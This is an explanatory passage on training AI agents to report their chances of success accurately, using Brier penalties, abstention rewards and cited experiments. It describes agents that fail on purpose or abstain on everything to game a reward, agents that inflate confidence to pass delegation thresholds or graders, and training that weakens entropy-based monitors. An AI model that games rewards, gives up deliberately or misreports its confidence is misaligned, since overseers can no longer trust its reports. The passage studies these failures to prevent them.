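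Ordinary software can also correct an agent's forecasts using past results that the agent doesn't see. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt calibration to the forecasts from GPT's ordinary reviews, which reduced the calibration error from 42% to 1%. Looking for bugs had reduced it only to 30%. Like other recalibration, Platt calibration did not improve discrimination, so GPT's AUROC remained 0.58 and a user would still have little idea which tasks to delegate.

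## Training an agent to report its chances accurately

A reward for success alone does not depend on the chance an agent states, so it does not correct the kind of overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents. Developers can encourage accuracy by adding a second reward that depends on the stated chance.

### The Brier score as a training penalty

The Brier score works as such a reward if training subtracts it. When the agent states a chance q, it loses (1 − q)² if it succeeds and q² if it fails. If its true chance is p, the expected penalty is

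p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The table shows the calculation for p = 0.3.

| Stated chance | Penalty after success | Penalty after failure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squares are essential because if the penalty were just the distance between q and the result, its expected value would be 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q. The agent would do best by reporting 0%.

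### Why the agent also needs a reward for success

An agent that reports its true chance of success, p, still receives an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and zero for one that always succeeds or always fails. If the Brier penalty is the only reward, the agent can therefore get a perfect score by failing on purpose and reporting 0%.

Adding a reward of 1 for success solves this. An honest agent's expected total becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises from 0.09 at a 30% chance of success to 0.64 at 80%. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the total is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. An agent with a 30% chance then expects −0.12 from an honest attempt and 0 from deliberate failure.

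In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that the equal combination rewards both accurate reports and the answer most likely to be right. They also show that the approach fails with some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit and can therefore outweigh any fixed reward for success. In a small guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence and got nothing right, while a model trained with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34% of the time.

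### Training with both rewards

Damani and colleagues used the combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), made responses that scored above the average for that question more likely.

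One version trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers tested each version on similar questions and on several unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
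|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| HotpotQA: success reward only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| HotpotQA: both rewards | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 39% | 47.8% | 45% |
| Mathematics: success reward only | 72.9% | 26% | 52.5% | 49% |
| Mathematics: both rewards | 72.7% | 10% | 50.9% | 25% |

On similar questions, calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, but discrimination improved less. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.50 with the success reward alone to 0.69 with both rewards, and the Brier score was 0.21. A constant forecast of 62% would have scored about 0.24, so the model had mostly learned the right average level of confidence.

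Adding the second reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. The model trained with both rewards had a calibration error of 9% without the analysis, while asking the success-only model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 37% to 34%. A separate model trained to judge the answers was also competitive. Its calibration error was 7% on HotpotQA, and its discrimination on mathematics was better than the combined reward's (0.78 against 0.67), but using it means running two models.

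### When the agent learns to give up

Deliberate failure also occurs outside toy problems. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on the hard problems in two mathematics datasets.

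| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Success minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts such losses on questions that the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. The same reward did no visible harm on BigMath but destroyed performance on DeepMath, so developers can't assume a reward is safe because it worked on one dataset.

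Even the equal combination can reduce accuracy. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, used it to train agents that search for information before answering. Their 3-billion-parameter agent answered 22% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 43% after training on success alone. A larger agent improved on those questions but dropped from 41% to 24% on unfamiliar ones. Xuan and colleagues point out that correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent reports zero confidence. This matters most for weak agents, because an attempt with accurately reported confidence earns only p² on average. At a 10% chance of success, that is 0.01 more than giving up, compared with 0.1 under the success reward alone.

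Their solution gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

If both weights equal β, the expected reward for an honest agent is p + βp², so trying is worthwhile even when success is unlikely. The small agent's accuracy recovered to 46%, but its calibration error was 30%, compared with 53% after success-only training and 9% with the equal combination. The weights must be equal because if β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 30% chance of success earns the most reward by reporting 46%.

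### Forecasting the outcome of a long task

Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent on a long task may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an agent that states its chance of eventual success at every step. Training compares each forecast with the final result. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find objects and put them in the right places.

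The agent was based on a version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained for 120 rounds. In each round it attempted four tasks six times each. Attempts that did better than their group's average earned a positive signal. Every step also earned 1 − (q − Y)², where q is the chance of success the agent reported and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Smaller rewards encouraged the right format and discouraged the agent from always reporting extreme numbers. A control agent received the success and format rewards but no reward for accurate forecasts.

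| Agent | Tasks completed | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 41.9% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Control | 18.8% | 42.9% | 0.253 | 0.71 |
| Brier reward, bonus for forecasts near 50% | 19.4% | 11.5% | 0.052 | 0.76 |
| Brier reward, bonus for forecasts far from the group's average | 18.9% | 5.4% | 0.044 | 0.79 |

The drop in the Brier score is less impressive than it looks. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Forecasting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have scored 0.054.

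The bonus for forecasts near 50% also distorts the reports. It adds 0.4q(1 − q) to the reward, which moves the report that earns the most reward from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. With an average chance of 5.7%, reports that maximize reward would average 18%. The trained agent's reports averaged 16%, so the bonus probably explains most of its remaining overconfidence.

### How much the step count explains

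In ALFWorld, an agent stops when it succeeds, so long attempts tend to be failures. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds at step 10 and another fails at step 50. A program that scores each step based only on its number, with later steps scoring lower, would have an AUROC of 0.90, because most of the failed attempt's steps come after step 10. But it would give both attempts the same score at step 5.

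The paper compares the agents' forecasts with this depth-only baseline. The table shows AUROC over all steps for the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter agents.

| Predictor | 7B, all tasks | 7B, attempts at the same task | 14B, all tasks | 14B, attempts at the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent's confidence | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Step count | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

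Step count was the better predictor in every column, and across all tasks it also beat every trained version of the 7B agent. But in the first three steps it did no better than chance, so the trained agents' improvement there reflects some real foresight.

This foresight was mainly about which tasks were hard. At the first step, before any feedback, AUROC across tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 in the four trained versions. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. This second comparison, which the researcher had chosen in advance as the main test, used only 7 to 13 tasks per version, so it could have missed a modest effect.

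How much training helps a user depends on what they use the agent's confidence to decide. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, training raised the share that belonged to successful attempts from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But it would not have helped a user who delegated only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, because the untrained agent already ranked whole tasks well enough for that. About 36% of the delegated tasks would have succeeded before training and 35–36% afterwards.

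The 14B agent's results were inconclusive. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance, and its success rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised the 7B agent's success rate from 15% to 26%. Its early forecasts also became better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same game. The control agent did about as well, so the reward for accurate forecasts may not be the cause.

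### Rewarding an agent for declining a task

Some users need an agent to decline when it is too unsure more than they need it to report a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how a penalty for errors determines when a model should decline. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and declining earns 0, then answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, where p is the chance of being correct. The model should therefore answer when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Most popular tests have no penalty, so guessing is always best. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating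 the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

Training an agent to decline is harder than the formula suggests. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for a safe fallback, such as admitting that the agent is stuck, undoing its changes or handing the task to another model. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to go there every time if c was 0.3 or more. An agent that solves 20% of mazes early in training averages only 0.2 by trying, so it gets more reward from the safe square. Once it always goes there, it never learns to solve the other mazes.

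Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as successes approach zero, so the agent has to keep trying. If its attempts succeed with a probability s below c, the best policy makes an attempt (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.3, this is 29%, whereas the best policy under the ordinary reward would make no attempts.

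On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the problems, down from 79.1%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that it declined to answer at least 73% of the problems and that at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. So when the model answers a problem, that does not mean it has an 80% chance of being right.

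An agent that declines a task also tells users less than one that reports a probability. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining and then asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 31%, compared with 3% for a model trained with the combined reward, because it only had to learn whether its chance of success was above or below 50%. A nurse and a manager with different thresholds would both find a probability more useful.

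Developers can also change how often an agent declines tasks without retraining it. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), two models for controlling robots declined only 18% and 15% of tasks in a benchmark that tests when robots should abstain. Telling them that declining was acceptable and showing them examples raised these rates to 94% and 89%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent still accepts tasks it can do. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HERA*. Improving the agent's harness and its practice tasks together raised the accuracy of its decisions to abstain from 61.7% to 83.3% on new tasks, and raised completion of feasible tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%. By contrast, the earlier harness search on customer-service tasks had halved completion.

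### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Calibration transfers only partly to unfamiliar questions. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, a model trained on HotpotQA with both rewards had a calibration error of 21% on new datasets, compared with 46% after success-only training. Its error on familiar questions was 3%. The version trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28 on new datasets, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. On unfamiliar questions, the HotpotQA version's confidences in contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

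Developers should test an agent's calibration on tasks with very different success rates, because a single new dataset can be misleading. The success-only model reported 85–100% confidence on everything, and it looked well calibrated on a test of common sense only because it happened to be right about 90% of the time there.

Xuan and colleagues found that better calibration carried over to similar settings. On unfamiliar factual questions, the three agents had calibration errors of 11–19% when trained with their reward, compared with 29–61% after success-only training. The agents also remained better calibrated when they switched from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. But calibration was still poor on hard problems. Even an agent trained directly on mathematics with a code interpreter had a calibration error above 50% on AIME problems.

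There is less evidence for long tasks. The ALFWorld and TextWorld agents were trained separately, so their results show that the method works in more than one environment, but not that calibration learned in one transfers to the other. The ALFWorld agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16% across the four versions. If the agent simply learned to be pessimistic, it would badly underestimate its chances on tasks where it usually succeeds.

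### Whether later training undoes it

Once developers stop rewarding accurate reports, nothing keeps the reports accurate. Suppose the hospital robot correctly reports a 40% chance of using the lift successfully, and further training that rewards only success raises its true chance to 70%. If the robot still reports 40%, its report is 30 percentage points too low.

More often, success-only training seems to make agents overconfident. In the two experiments by Damani and colleagues, it raised the calibration error on new datasets from 40% to 46% and from 45% to 49%. Xuan and colleagues looked at questions that an agent got wrong both before and after training. With a search tool, the agent's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95%. With a code interpreter, it fell from 97% to 87% on one set of mathematics problems, perhaps because an agent can learn from error messages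 that something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something. All these experiments began with ordinary models, so we can only infer how success-only training would affect an agent that has already learned to report accurately. Keeping the Brier penalty in every later stage of training is a sensible precaution.

Training can also make other warning signs less reliable. Before the agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* was trained on recorded runs, the entropy of the words it generated predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. After training, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 in a simulated online shop. The agent had become most decisive at steps in runs that failed. A monitor that relied on entropy would need retesting after each round of training.

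### When people reward confidence

If users or graders prefer confident reports, training on their ratings can make an accurate agent overstate its chances. Suppose an agent with a chance p of success reports q, and training adds a bonus of b × q to the Brier reward. The agent then maximizes its expected reward by reporting p + b/2, capped at 100%. With b = 0.2, a robot with a 30% chance of success would report 40%, and one with a 92% chance would report 100%. Developers could correct reports below 100% by subtracting ten points, but they could not distinguish a 92% chance from certainty because the robot would report 100% for both.

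Rewards based on delegation can have the same effect. If the nurse delegates only above 70%, and the robot earns a reward for each completed delivery but gets no penalty for failures, it gains by reporting at least 71% for every job. Subtracting wasted staff time from its reward removes this incentive. A delegated job then earns 6 − 20(1 − p) minutes on average, which is negative when p is below 70%. But the robot earns the same whether it reports 71% or 99% for a job above that threshold, so training still needs a Brier penalty to make the reported number accurate.

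Developers can also introduce a bias through the shape of the penalty. Tan and colleagues designed rewards under which honest reporting still maximizes expected reward, but which penalize being 20 points too confident less than being 20 points too cautious. Models trained with these rewards tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the Brier penalty.

An agent learns to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from real success. If a set of tests passes every working program but also 10% of broken ones, an agent that writes working code half the time will learn to report a 55% chance of success. Its reports will look perfectly calibrated against those tests, and people will find the error only if they check a sample of the passed programs more thoroughly.
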